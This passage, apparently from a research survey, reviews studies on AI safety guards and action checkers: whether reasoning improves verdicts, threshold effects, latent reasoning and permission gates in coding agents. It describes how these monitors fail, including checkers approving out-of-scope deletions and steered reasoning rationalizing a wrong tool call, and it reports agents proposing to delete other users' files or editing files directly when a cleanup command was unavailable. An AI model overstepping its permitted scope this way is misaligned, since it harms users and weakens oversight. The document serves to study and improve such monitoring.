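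Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found much the same with Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 8B on three sets of paired answers. Relative to the extra computation, reasoning helped most in math and coding. It helped little in safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes hurt. The potential gain from choosing case by case whether to reason also shrank as the models grew, since the larger ones made fewer mistakes without reasoning.

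The examples suggest why the results vary so much. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as an intermediate step in a proof. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and harmful when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. An action checker could easily make the same mistake, for example by blocking an authorised deletion because the folder's name breaks a naming convention.

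The "non-reasoning" judge was prompted to give a short explanation before its verdict, so Zhang and colleagues compared a little reasoning with a lot. Their results don't show how either would compare with a one-word verdict.

These findings may carry over to some actions. For example, I expect reasoning to help when checking whether a database command does what the agent intends, because that is a lot like checking code.

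Deciding whether the user authorised the command is more like the safety pairs, where the gains were small. The evidence is also limited because all the models are far smaller than those that review actions in current products, and a larger model may already get the easier checks right in one word.

### Taking the explanation away

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing the reasoning. Thirteen models compared answers and explained themselves before giving a verdict, then repeated the test with an instruction to give only the verdict. The test had 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all came from one model, so the differences were subtle.

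The measure was consistency. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and Feng and colleagues counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. On the easy set, 10 of the 13 models became less consistent without an explanation. On the hard set, 7 became less consistent and 6 more consistent. Some of the hard-set results were:

| Judge | Conflicting verdicts, with explanation | Conflicting verdicts, verdict only |
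|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation and that some of the strongest do as well or better without it. The pattern is real but has exceptions. Without the explanation, GPT-4o-mini improved even though it is a small model, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse. DeepSeek-V3, which they count among the top models, was less consistent than Qwen3-30B when both gave explanations.

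A simpler reason for Gemini-2.5-Pro's steady result may be that, as a reasoning model, it works through a problem before writing its reply, even when told to leave out the explanation.

Consistency is also different from accuracy. The judges could call a tie, and a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself. The less consistent of the 13 models did tend to make more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89), but this doesn't establish that DeepSeek-V3 became more accurate when it stopped explaining. The study is therefore weak evidence about action checkers. There is some reason to think that a modest model's one-word verdicts are unstable, but the study does little to show that a strong model judges better without explaining.

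Feng and colleagues also tried having several copies of a model debate before the verdict. With Qwen3-4B, conflicting verdicts on the hard set rose from 38.6% to 65.1%. Written reasoning can entrench a first impression as well as correct it. In one debate, the first speaker confidently but wrongly stated that a certain meteorite impact had produced no glassy debris, and the others built on this without checking it.

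### Verdicts that reasoning fixed and broke

An overall gain from reasoning can hide many individual verdicts that changed for better or worse. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted these changes in *ADAGUARD*. Their system, built at the bank Capital One, checks a user's message against a list of written policies supplied with the request, and decides for each policy whether to reason. Whenever the model chose to reason during training, the researchers also had it give a verdict on the same message and policy without reasoning. They counted a verdict as fixed if only the reasoned version was right, and as broken if only the unreasoned version was right.

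Jayarao and colleagues published matching figures for their 4B judge, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model and task | Only the reasoned verdict right | Only the unreasoned verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, math and code | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, hard chat | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, safety | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary chat | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B, messages against policies | about 23% | about 17% |
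| Nemotron-Nano-4B, messages against policies | about 20% | about 18% |

The last two rows come from late in training and cover only the policies that the model chose to reason about, mostly ones it had predicted would be difficult. Reasoning changed about two in five of these verdicts, and only slightly more than half of the changes were improvements. Yet the training penalised turning a right verdict into a wrong one more heavily than giving a verdict that was wrong with or without reasoning.

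Some of the broken verdicts are probably due to chance. Both versions involve random sampling, so a model can give different answers to the same question. If a model had a 78% chance of being right each time, with or without reasoning, then 0.78 × 0.22, or about 17%, of its verdicts would appear fixed and another 17% broken. The difference between the two columns, about 6 points for Gemma and 2 for Nemotron, is more reliable.

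The benefit was again concentrated in the hard cases. Kazemi Rad and colleagues labelled difficulty by how well three other models' verdicts agreed. On hard policies, reasoning raised Gemma's F1 score by 7 to 9 points before the final stage of training, and the fully trained Nemotron's from 21.8 to 44.9. (F1 combines the share of real violations that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) On easy policies, reasoning made almost no difference. Across all the tests, Gemma scored 89.3 without reasoning and 89.7 with it.

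AdaGuard judges text, but its task resembles a permission check because the model has to apply rules it hasn't seen before. Two things limit the comparison. A user's message is much shorter than an agent's history, so there are fewer facts to look up. And language models generated the policies and most of the reference verdicts, so the rules may be tidier than a real company's.

### How much reasoning is enough

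Only one of these studies tested models on judging actions. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. People then labelled each step with the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, the largest, then Terra, then Luna) tried to reproduce the labels at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives their average scores over the four labels. These are F1 scores averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers, so the rarer answer counts equally. People scored 95.4.

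| Effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.0 |
| Low | 78.4 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| Medium | 80.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| High | 81.5 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Extra high | 82.0 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| Maximum | 82.0 | 80.9 | 75.7 |

All three models did best at maximum effort, but Terra did worse with low, medium or high effort than with none. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small budget may cut the written reasoning short, while a model that answers directly relies on its internal computation and so loses nothing. The budgets were indeed tiny, with Terra writing only about 650 more tokens at low effort than with no reasoning, for an entire recording with some 220 human labels. Rovai's checkers had up to 512 tokens for a single action, so Terra's drop in performance doesn't mean that a few hundred tokens per action would be too few.

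The averages also hide which judgements improved. For Sol, they were:

| Label | No reasoning | Maximum effort | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal served | 94.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible | 67.5 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Makes progress | 69.5 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completes subgoal | 67.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Nearly all of the gain came from recognising when a subgoal was complete. Without that label, Sol's average would have risen only from 77.2 to 77.9. To recognise completion, a judge has to follow the state of the task through a long recording, and written steps should help with that kind of look-up. But a checker that reviews an action before it runs can't see whether the action completed anything. Its decision is closer to judging whether the goal is feasible and whether the step will help.

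On progress, low effort was worse than none for all three models, by 4 to 7 points, and Luna never got back to its score without reasoning. (These figures need some care. Wang and colleagues scored progress only where the judge had got the earlier labels right, so each effort level covers slightly different steps.)

More reasoning effort made Sol and Terra worse at judging feasibility. People marked the subgoal as infeasible 15.3% of the time, for example because a menu lacked the option that the task required. Sol gave that answer 9.7% of the time without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. Even if all of those answers were right, Sol at maximum effort would have recognised only about a third of the infeasible cases. Perhaps a longer search turns up more routes that look workable. An action checker with this tendency would let an agent keep trying something that can't succeed.

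More effort can also lower accuracy overall. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran SafeGuard-20b, an open OpenAI model for judging text against policies, at three settings. Its average F1 was 90.5 at low effort, 90.0 at medium and 82.0 at high. The drop at high effort could reflect worse judgement, or long replies that failed to end in a usable verdict. The average time per message rose from 8 seconds to 22 and then 63, a delay that would be hard to accept before every action an agent takes.

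In other cases, extra reasoning effort barely changes accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 10 reasoning models mark answers to 600 difficult exam questions as right or wrong. The judges were right 96.5% of the time at medium effort, the default, and 96.4% at low effort, a difference of 21 errors in 18,000 verdicts.

This result is narrower than it seems, because the judges had the correct answer and mostly had to match one answer against another. All 60 versions of the judge agreed on 429 of the 600 items. The study also used the judges' own verdict as the reference wherever at least 90% of them agreed, which raises every accuracy figure. On the 47 items where they disagreed most, which people settled by hand, accuracy was 64.2% at default effort and 64.5% at low effort, so extra effort didn't help with the difficult items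 either. The study had no condition without reasoning, so it can't show whether a one-word verdict would have done as well. Among checks on agents' actions, the closest equivalent is a check against a clear written rule, but few action checks come with an answer key.

### More effort or a better model

Using a larger model can improve scores more than raising effort, though the returns diminish. In Wang and colleagues' test at maximum effort, moving from Luna to Terra added 5.2 points at ten times the cost, and moving from Terra to Sol added 1.1 points at 1.6 times the cost. Raising effort was sometimes the cheaper way to improve. Terra at maximum effort slightly beat Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less, and Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price.

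Reasoning was fairly cheap in that test because each recording took about 145,000 tokens to read. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised Sol's total cost by only 32%. Reasoning also adds relatively little to the cost of an action checker that rereads a long history before every action, although the user still has to wait for the extra text.

The choice of model affects the kind of errors made as well as their number. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 96.3% and 96.4%, but Sonnet accepted about 105 wrong answers and DeepSeek about 57. DeepSeek rejected more correct answers. If the same tendencies carried over to actions, Sonnet would miss nearly twice as many bad actions as DeepSeek. For most models, reasoning effort had little effect on the balance between wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected. For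 Qwen 3.8 27B, however, low effort reduced the wrong answers accepted from 38 to 28 and raised the correct answers rejected from 11 to 28.

More detailed prompts also made the judges stricter. With the most detailed prompts, which included principles, examples and a step-by-step procedure, the judges accepted about 249 wrong answers in 12,000 verdicts, compared with 330 under the shortest prompts. But they also rejected about 226 correct answers, compared with 76. All of these judges were reasoning models, so switching reasoning on can't explain the change. A longer prompt may have made Rovai's reasoned checkers stricter in the same way.

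### Reasoning only on the hard cases

Since most of the gain comes from hard cases, a checker could save time by reasoning only on those. AdaGuard does this. With Gemma, it scored 90.3, slightly higher than when it always reasoned, and wrote about a third less text. Zhang and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide whether to reason about each pair of answers. On data similar to its training data, it matched or beat constant reasoning with about half the computation. Asking Qwen3-4B whether it needed to reason didn't work, because it chose reasoning for almost everything.

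Neither group tried reasoning only about the hard cases when checking actions, where this approach carries a particular risk. The selector has to judge which cases are hard before any reasoning is done, so it is most likely to miss those where reasoning would correct a first impression. For example, the deletion of "billing_tests_old" looks easy because the name fits the request, and a selector could send it straight to a one-word verdict.

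## The case for a short verdict

A checker's written reasoning can't add any facts, because the model bases it on the request, history and proposed action it already has. Reasoning can only make the verdict easier to work out. That helps when a verdict takes several steps, but many safety decisions seem to take only one, such as deciding that an agent shouldn't email a customer list to a stranger. In such cases the reasoning adds delay and cost. It may also do harm if the model uses it to justify a wrong initial answer and becomes more confident in that answer.

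Most of the evidence for this view comes from text moderation, where a model labels a user's message or an assistant's reply as safe or unsafe. Studies of judges also support it, since reasoning helped the judges far less with safety questions than with math and code.

### One model trained with and without reasoning

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran the kind of comparison that Rovai's test lacked. The training data came from GuardReasoner, a 2025 moderation model that reasons before giving its verdict. Each of the 127,465 examples contains a conversation, the correct labels and written reasoning that leads to them. Na trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to give only the labels, using the same data and training schedule for both. Na did the same with T5-base, an older and smaller model, and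 trained each version three times.

| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | cannot write | 82.90 |

The F1 scores are averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. Results varied by up to 0.4 points between training runs, so Llama's difference of 0.07 points is too small to be meaningful. T5 scored 7 points lower with reasoning, but Na gives this result less weight because models of that design may make errors when they continue from their own text.

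The third model, which Na released as LeanGuard, reads the whole input at once and outputs labels directly. It scored slightly higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion (82.05) and 3 billion parameters (82.50). Since ModernBERT is also a newer model, Na claims only that a small labelling model is good enough, and uses the Llama comparison as the evidence against reasoning.

Na estimates that a one-word verdict takes about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoned one. This assumes that the model reprocesses the whole input for every token of reasoning. In practice, software stores and reuses most of that work, so the real saving is probably smaller.

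### Reasoning after the decision

Na argues that reasoning makes no difference because the trained model reaches a verdict first and then writes reasons for it. The training encourages this because the reasoning in every example supports the label that follows.

Na offers two measurements as evidence. Na had the model redo its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the verdict from the numbers inside the model. The probe's confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

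Neither measurement settles whether the reasoning is useful, because useful and useless reasoning are both likely to produce stable verdicts. For example, someone who does the same long division twice will usually get the same answer, even though the written steps produced it. Na's argument depends on how often the reasoned verdict differs from the one the model would have given immediately, and resampling doesn't measure that.

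The probe's result is also ambiguous. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that such probes detect features of a question that determine the answer, such as plausibility, rather than a stored answer. Na's probe might have detected that a text was about violence before the model had reached a verdict.

Models without Na's training do change their verdicts. Chegini and colleagues had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which had no special training in moderation, label the same texts with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others. (The model's overall accuracy still fell, from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must have missed more of the unsafe texts.)

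*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for early decisions, from a study of how two reasoning models acting as agents decide whether to call a tool. A probe could predict the decision before the model had written a word. It scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The early prediction matched the model's decision after reasoning more than 80% of the time.

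They then pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite decision. With the strongest push towards calling a tool, Qwen3-4B reversed its decision in 62% of cases on one set of tasks when it reasoned and in 29% when it didn't. The reasoning often rationalized the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, its reasoning justified a call to set the volume to 100.

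This is worrying for a checker, since we hope reasoning makes a model harder to mislead. But the push continued while the model was writing, so it may have distorted the reasoning directly. And if the early prediction matches the final decision a little over 80% of the time, up to a fifth of decisions may still change while the model reasons, and those could be the important ones for a checker that reviews thousands of actions.

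Written steps seem to matter more when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. It then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school math problems, which it found easy, compared with 22.3% on general-knowledge exams and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error can't explain the rise, because wrong numbers, which rarely mattered in the school problems, led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic.

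Na's explanation is therefore plausible for short texts that a model can label immediately, but much less plausible for a permission check that requires several look-ups. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) also found a model whose answer was almost never available early in its reasoning and built up step by step. On hard tasks, however, one wrong step can make the verdict wrong.

### Confidence pushed to the extremes

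Even if reasoning makes a checker more accurate overall, it can make the checker worse at the low false-block rates people use in practice. An agent may take 200 acceptable actions in a long session. A checker that blocks 15% of them would stop the agent about 30 times, and one that blocks 1% would stop it about twice. A user would probably tolerate only the second checker.

The moderation model that Chegini and colleagues trained, which caught so little at a strict threshold, was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that learned from the GuardReasoner data. With reasoning, its accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 76.9% without. But at strict thresholds it caught far less of the unsafe text when it reasoned:

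| False-block rate | Unsafe text caught, with reasoning | Unsafe text caught, without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

To find out why, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning short after each token and measured the probability that the model would answer "Unsafe". For one harmless message, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as an untrained Llama model reasoned. On average, it also rose to near certainty across all the safe texts that the models wrongly flagged, including those flagged by the trained model.

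An invented example shows how this defeats a threshold. Suppose that a checker scores 100 unsafe texts and 1,000 safe ones, and blocks everything above 0.5:

| Score for "Unsafe" | Unsafe, with reasoning | Safe, with reasoning | Unsafe, without | Safe, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 75 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 45 | 190 |
| Below 0.5 | 23 | 895 | 15 | 800 |

The reasoned verdicts are right 88% of the time and the one-word verdicts 80%. But the checker may be allowed to block only 10 of the safe texts. Without reasoning, the model was unsure about most of its false alarms, so a threshold of 0.9 meets that limit and still catches 40 unsafe texts. With reasoning, the same threshold blocks 100 safe texts. To block only 10, the threshold would have to be set among the scores just below 1. If safe and unsafe texts are thoroughly mixed there, the checker would catch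 only 7 or 8 unsafe ones.

Reasoning does harm when it raises the scores of false alarms to the level of real ones. Extreme scores alone wouldn't matter if they kept the texts in the right order, because a threshold of 0.999 can still separate 0.9999 from 0.99. As Na points out, stretching a scale changes nothing as long as the ranking stays the same.

The ranking also helps to explain why Chegini and colleagues found a gain in accuracy where Na, using the same training data, found no gain in F1. For a randomly chosen pair of one unsafe and one safe text, the trained model scored the unsafe text higher 88.4% of the time without reasoning and 85.5% of the time with it. The version without reasoning ranked texts better but was less accurate at the default threshold, probably because that threshold was wrong for it.

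Chegini and colleagues also found this pattern in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters that had no moderation training. All eight caught more unsafe text at a 1% false-block rate when they didn't reason. The gap ranged from about 2 to 24 points and was widest for two models built to reason. At a 15% false-block rate, it almost disappeared for three of the four larger general-purpose models and was small for the fourth. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes a similar effect in models that grade answers. Reasoning concentrated their scores on a single grade, and removing the reasoning often improved the results.

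### Combining the two scores

The simplest remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Chegini and colleagues show that this helps mainly in hallucination detection, where a model checks whether a supplied document supports an answer. On questions about Covid-19 research, at a 1% false-block rate, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unsupported answers when run without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged.

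On safety, the results are mixed:

| Model | Caught at 1% false blocks: reasoning / none / average | Accuracy: reasoning / none / average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.5% / 21.7% / 20.0% | 65.8% / 54.5% / 67.2% |
| Llama 8B | 29.5% / 31.8% / 31.9% | 77.7% / 80.0% / 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% / 33.5% / 34.3% | 78.9% / 78.6% / 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.4% / 32.6% / 33.9% | 81.9% / 79.4% / 81.8% |
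| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.1% / 36.1% / 33.0% | 81.8% / 80.5% / 82.2% |

The average is never much worse than the better method on either measure, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who needs to do well on both. At a 1% false-block rate, though, it catches about as much as the short verdict alone (more for three of the models and less for two), and it takes slightly more compute than reasoning about every action. Running the quick check first and reasoning only about the actions it flags would take less compute, and some deployed products do this.

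Another remedy is to tell the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it is, say, 90% certain. On one set of user messages, this raised the share of unsafe messages that QwQ-32B caught when it reasoned from 21.5% to 40.1%, which closed only part of the gap.

Both the averaging and the advantage of short verdicts depend on access to the model's probabilities, which many products don't expose. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, it caught 15.5% of unsafe text with reasoning and 10.0% without, at a 1% false-block rate. Using the probabilities from the same replies instead caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. Someone who can't see the probabilities would have no reason to prefer the short verdict here.

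### From moderating text to checking actions

The two main studies are not fully independent, because both trained models on the GuardReasoner data and they share most of their test sets. A flaw in that data, such as reasoning that is too tidy or labels that depend on a few words, could affect both. Na's models were also tiny by current standards, and the one that Chegini and colleagues trained for safety had 8 billion parameters.

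A larger model, GPT-4o, did gain from reasoning on much the same tests. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports that its average F1 on five sets of user messages was 74.2 without reasoning and 80.6 with it. GPT-4o had no training on these labels, so reasoning may have helped it work out what counts as harmful, which a trained guard has already learned. Most action checkers also lack this training, because they are general models with a set of instructions.

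The texts are also short. LeanGuard matched the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner while reading at most 512 tokens, but an agent's history can run to many thousands. Na expects reasoning to help when a decision involves multi-step policies, combinations of rules or tool look-ups. The folder-deletion rule from the previous section, which involves an owner, a date and a backup, is such a case.

Hallucination detection gives some idea of what would happen there, because the model has to compare a claim with a document. When QwQ-32B judged answers about companies' financial reports, its accuracy was 89.5% with reasoning and 60.2% without. On passages that require counting or arithmetic, it was 80.4% with reasoning and 54.7% without. Across all six sets, the short verdict still caught more hallucinations at a 1% false-block rate (51.8%, compared with 39.2%), but the two caught about the same share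 at 3%, and reasoning caught more at 5% and above.

A checker that has to look things up may therefore need reasoning even at a fairly strict setting, because a threshold is of little use if the model can't tell good answers from bad ones. For the financial reports, reasoning was slightly ahead at 1% and far ahead at 15%, where it caught 92.0% of unsupported answers, compared with 29.6% for the short verdict.

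### Weighing a safe and an unsafe reading

If a model defends its first impression, one remedy is to make it argue both sides. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guard called ARBITER to do this. It writes the best case that a message is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, a short comparison, and then its verdict. For a question about how to kill a computer process, the case for safe would be that "kill" is an ordinary technical term.

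ARBITER also changed how the model learns. Ordinary training gives every token equal weight, so a one-word label counts for very little beside dozens of tokens of reasoning. Islam and colleagues averaged the errors separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output, and gave the label ten times the weight of the reasoning. These are the average F1 scores over nine combinations of training and test data:

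| Reasoning | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | not run |
| One line of reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Safe and unsafe readings | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With ordinary training, both kinds of reasoning made the guard worse than having none. Weighted training more than made up the loss, and arguing both sides added another point. There was no run with weighted training and no reasoning, so it's impossible to tell whether ARBITER's 1.6-point lead over no reasoning comes from the reasoning or the training.

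The table also casts some doubt on Na's result. Na's reasoning model learned from the reasoning and the labels together, apparently with equal weight on every token. If the reasoning outweighed the labels in training, a better training method might have let reasoning outperform one-word verdicts.

Writing both readings is slow. When handling messages in large batches, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per message, while a guard without reasoning took 0.067. Two people who read 200 examples also found that ARBITER's verdict matched its comparison of the readings in only about 85% of them.

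### Reasoning without writing it out

A guard can also take extra steps before its verdict without producing any text. In latent reasoning, the model passes its internal state directly from one step to the next instead of turning it into a word. Sai and colleagues built CoLaGuard to reason this way. They first trained a model to write out its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time, until only six hidden steps and the labels were left.

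With 8 billion parameters, CoLaGuard scored 84.2 on user messages and was 12.9 times faster than the GuardReasoner model of the same size, which scored 84.4. But this doesn't show that CoLaGuard's hidden steps do any reasoning, because Na's model matched its reasoning counterpart after training on the labels alone.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) applies the idea to ARBITER. Its guard, LR-Guard, has 32 hidden slots for the safe reading, the unsafe reading and the comparison, and processes them all in one pass. It averaged 79.8 on the nine combinations, against 79.6 for ARBITER over the same number of training runs. LR-Guard took about half a second to judge a single message, while ARBITER took nearly ten seconds. This is the relevant comparison for an agent that has to wait for each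 verdict.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the slots mattered by replacing one message's slot contents with another's. The guard became more confident in the right answer when the two messages had the same label, and generally less confident when they had opposite labels. The slots therefore influence the verdict, but they could be storing only "safe" or "unsafe" rather than two competing arguments.

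When a checker's reasoning is hidden, a person has nothing to read when it blocks an action. LR-Guard can write an explanation on request, and *RealGuard* (2026) has a separate component for the same purpose. LR-Guard writes its explanation after the verdict and learned to imitate ARBITER's text, so the explanation isn't a reliable record of how the guard reached its verdict.

Two other systems come closer to checking actions. *LPG* (2026) applies written policies. With 10 hidden steps, it nearly matches the accuracy of full written reasoning and is about 11 times as fast. *DRAFT* (2026) judges whole records of what an agent did, which may contain a few risky steps among many ordinary ones. It was more accurate than a model trained directly on the labels and one that wrote a summary before judging. So some intermediate work seems to help on long records, even if the checker never writes it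 down.

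## The case for better information and explicit rules

Sometimes the right verdict depends on information the checker wasn't given, such as whether the agent in the billing example may delete colleagues' files. One-word and reasoned checkers then both have to guess. People who hold the third position would rather give the checker the rules that decide the case and the facts about what the action will do. They add that once both are available, ordinary software can often apply the rules, and will do so the same way every time.

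*SudoBench* (2026) gives an idea of how little a model can do without the rule. Its cases come in pairs, with one authorised request and one unauthorised request. Without any information about authorization, the two requests in a pair look identical. Models then carried out both in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They got both right in 5.8%, which leaves 4.6% where they got both wrong, so they did about as well as chance. Labels that gave the source of an instruction or the permitted scope of the session raised success to about 50% on the pairs that each label was designed for. (These models were agents deciding whether to act, but a checker faces the same problem.)

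### Permission checks with unstated limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the checker in Claude Code with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that give ambiguous permission. The requests ask an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up old files or delete branches. The user's aim is clear, but the request is deliberately vague about the target, the scope or the risk.

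The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and Claude Code let 81.0% of the out-of-scope ones run. Some of these never reached the checker, because Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check, and 36.8% of the 253 actions were such edits. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, for example, agents edited the underlying files instead. Among the 160 actions that the checker reviewed, it blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which were which. Its error rates were much higher than those Anthropic reports for everyday use, where most requests are less ambiguous.

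Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 requests to Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Qwen Code (Alibaba's). They recorded every action each agent submitted to its checker, along with the verdict. An action counted as out of scope if any of its targets fell outside those the benchmark's reference answer permits.

| Product and checker model | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
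|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code, Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of the good actions than of the bad ones, but none of the three products showed a statistically significant difference between the two rates. The products can't be ranked by these figures because each one reviewed only its own agent's actions.

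Yang and colleagues then looked for the information a checker would have needed. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed to delete someone else's files, and the checker approved.

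Calling this a mistake of judgement seems a bit harsh, because a careful person with the same request couldn't have known the rule either, though they would probably have asked. So the miss rates of 54% to 93% mostly show that these checkers approve actions when they have no basis for a decision. They are much weaker evidence of how well the checkers apply rules they know.

The vaguest requests led to most of the out-of-scope proposals. When requests named their target, at most 3% led to such a proposal. When they gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my", the figure was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex.

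### Why stronger models and more context didn't help

Using a more capable model does not supply a missing rule. Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests to a stronger model from each vendor. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because of Opus 5.5's refusals, described earlier.

They also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under a common procedure, in ten settings. The models missed between 29% and 87% of the bad actions, depending on the setting. In the setting that best separated good actions from bad, the model still missed 29% of the bad ones and blocked 30% of the good ones.

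More facts didn't help either, as long as the rules were missing. In the common procedure, the checker first saw only the request and the agent's commands. Yang and colleagues then added the outputs of the agent's tools, and after that the current attributes of each target, such as its owner and status. They repeated all of this with the missing rules written into the request. The figures are miss rates, pooled over the ten settings:

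| What the checker received | Rules missing | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and commands | 58% | 9% |
| Also tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| Also attributes of the targets | 59% | 1% |

Information about who owns a file helps only if the checker also has a rule that ownership matters. Once it has that rule, the extra facts remove most of the remaining misses.

Job cancellations showed most clearly how facts and rules depend on each other. A cancellation command often contains only the job's ID number, and the job's owner appears only in the output of an earlier query. When checkers were given the rules but no tool outputs, they missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, no better than the 55% they missed under the original requests. When they were also given the outputs, they missed 4%. Neither Claude Code's checker nor Qwen Code's reads tool outputs.

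### Stating the rules

The rule that Yang and colleagues added to each request was a short scope statement. One of them, for example, permits deleting only files in the development environment that belong to the user Alex and to the authentication component. The statement doesn't list the permitted files, so the checker still has to match each target against the conditions. The products' own checkers then judged the recorded actions again:

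| Product | Misses, before → after | False blocks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20% and 26% (two runs) | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the checkers hadn't simply become stricter. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions under the original requests, compared with 2 when the scope statements were included.

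The main weakness of this result is that the added rules are the ones that define the labels. Yang and colleagues derived them from the reference answers, so every rule was complete and correct. The experiment therefore measures how well a checker applies a perfect rule, which is probably close to the best case. The experiment didn't test partial or mistaken rules, such as one that gives the owner but omits the component, and real users will write plenty of those. It does show that the checkers could tell most of these actions apart once they had the criterion.

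Even with a perfect rule, Codex's checker approved some actions that it had identified as unauthorised. The checker rates how well the user's request authorises an action and how risky the action is before giving a verdict. In the second run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it also rated as high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was reversible or small.

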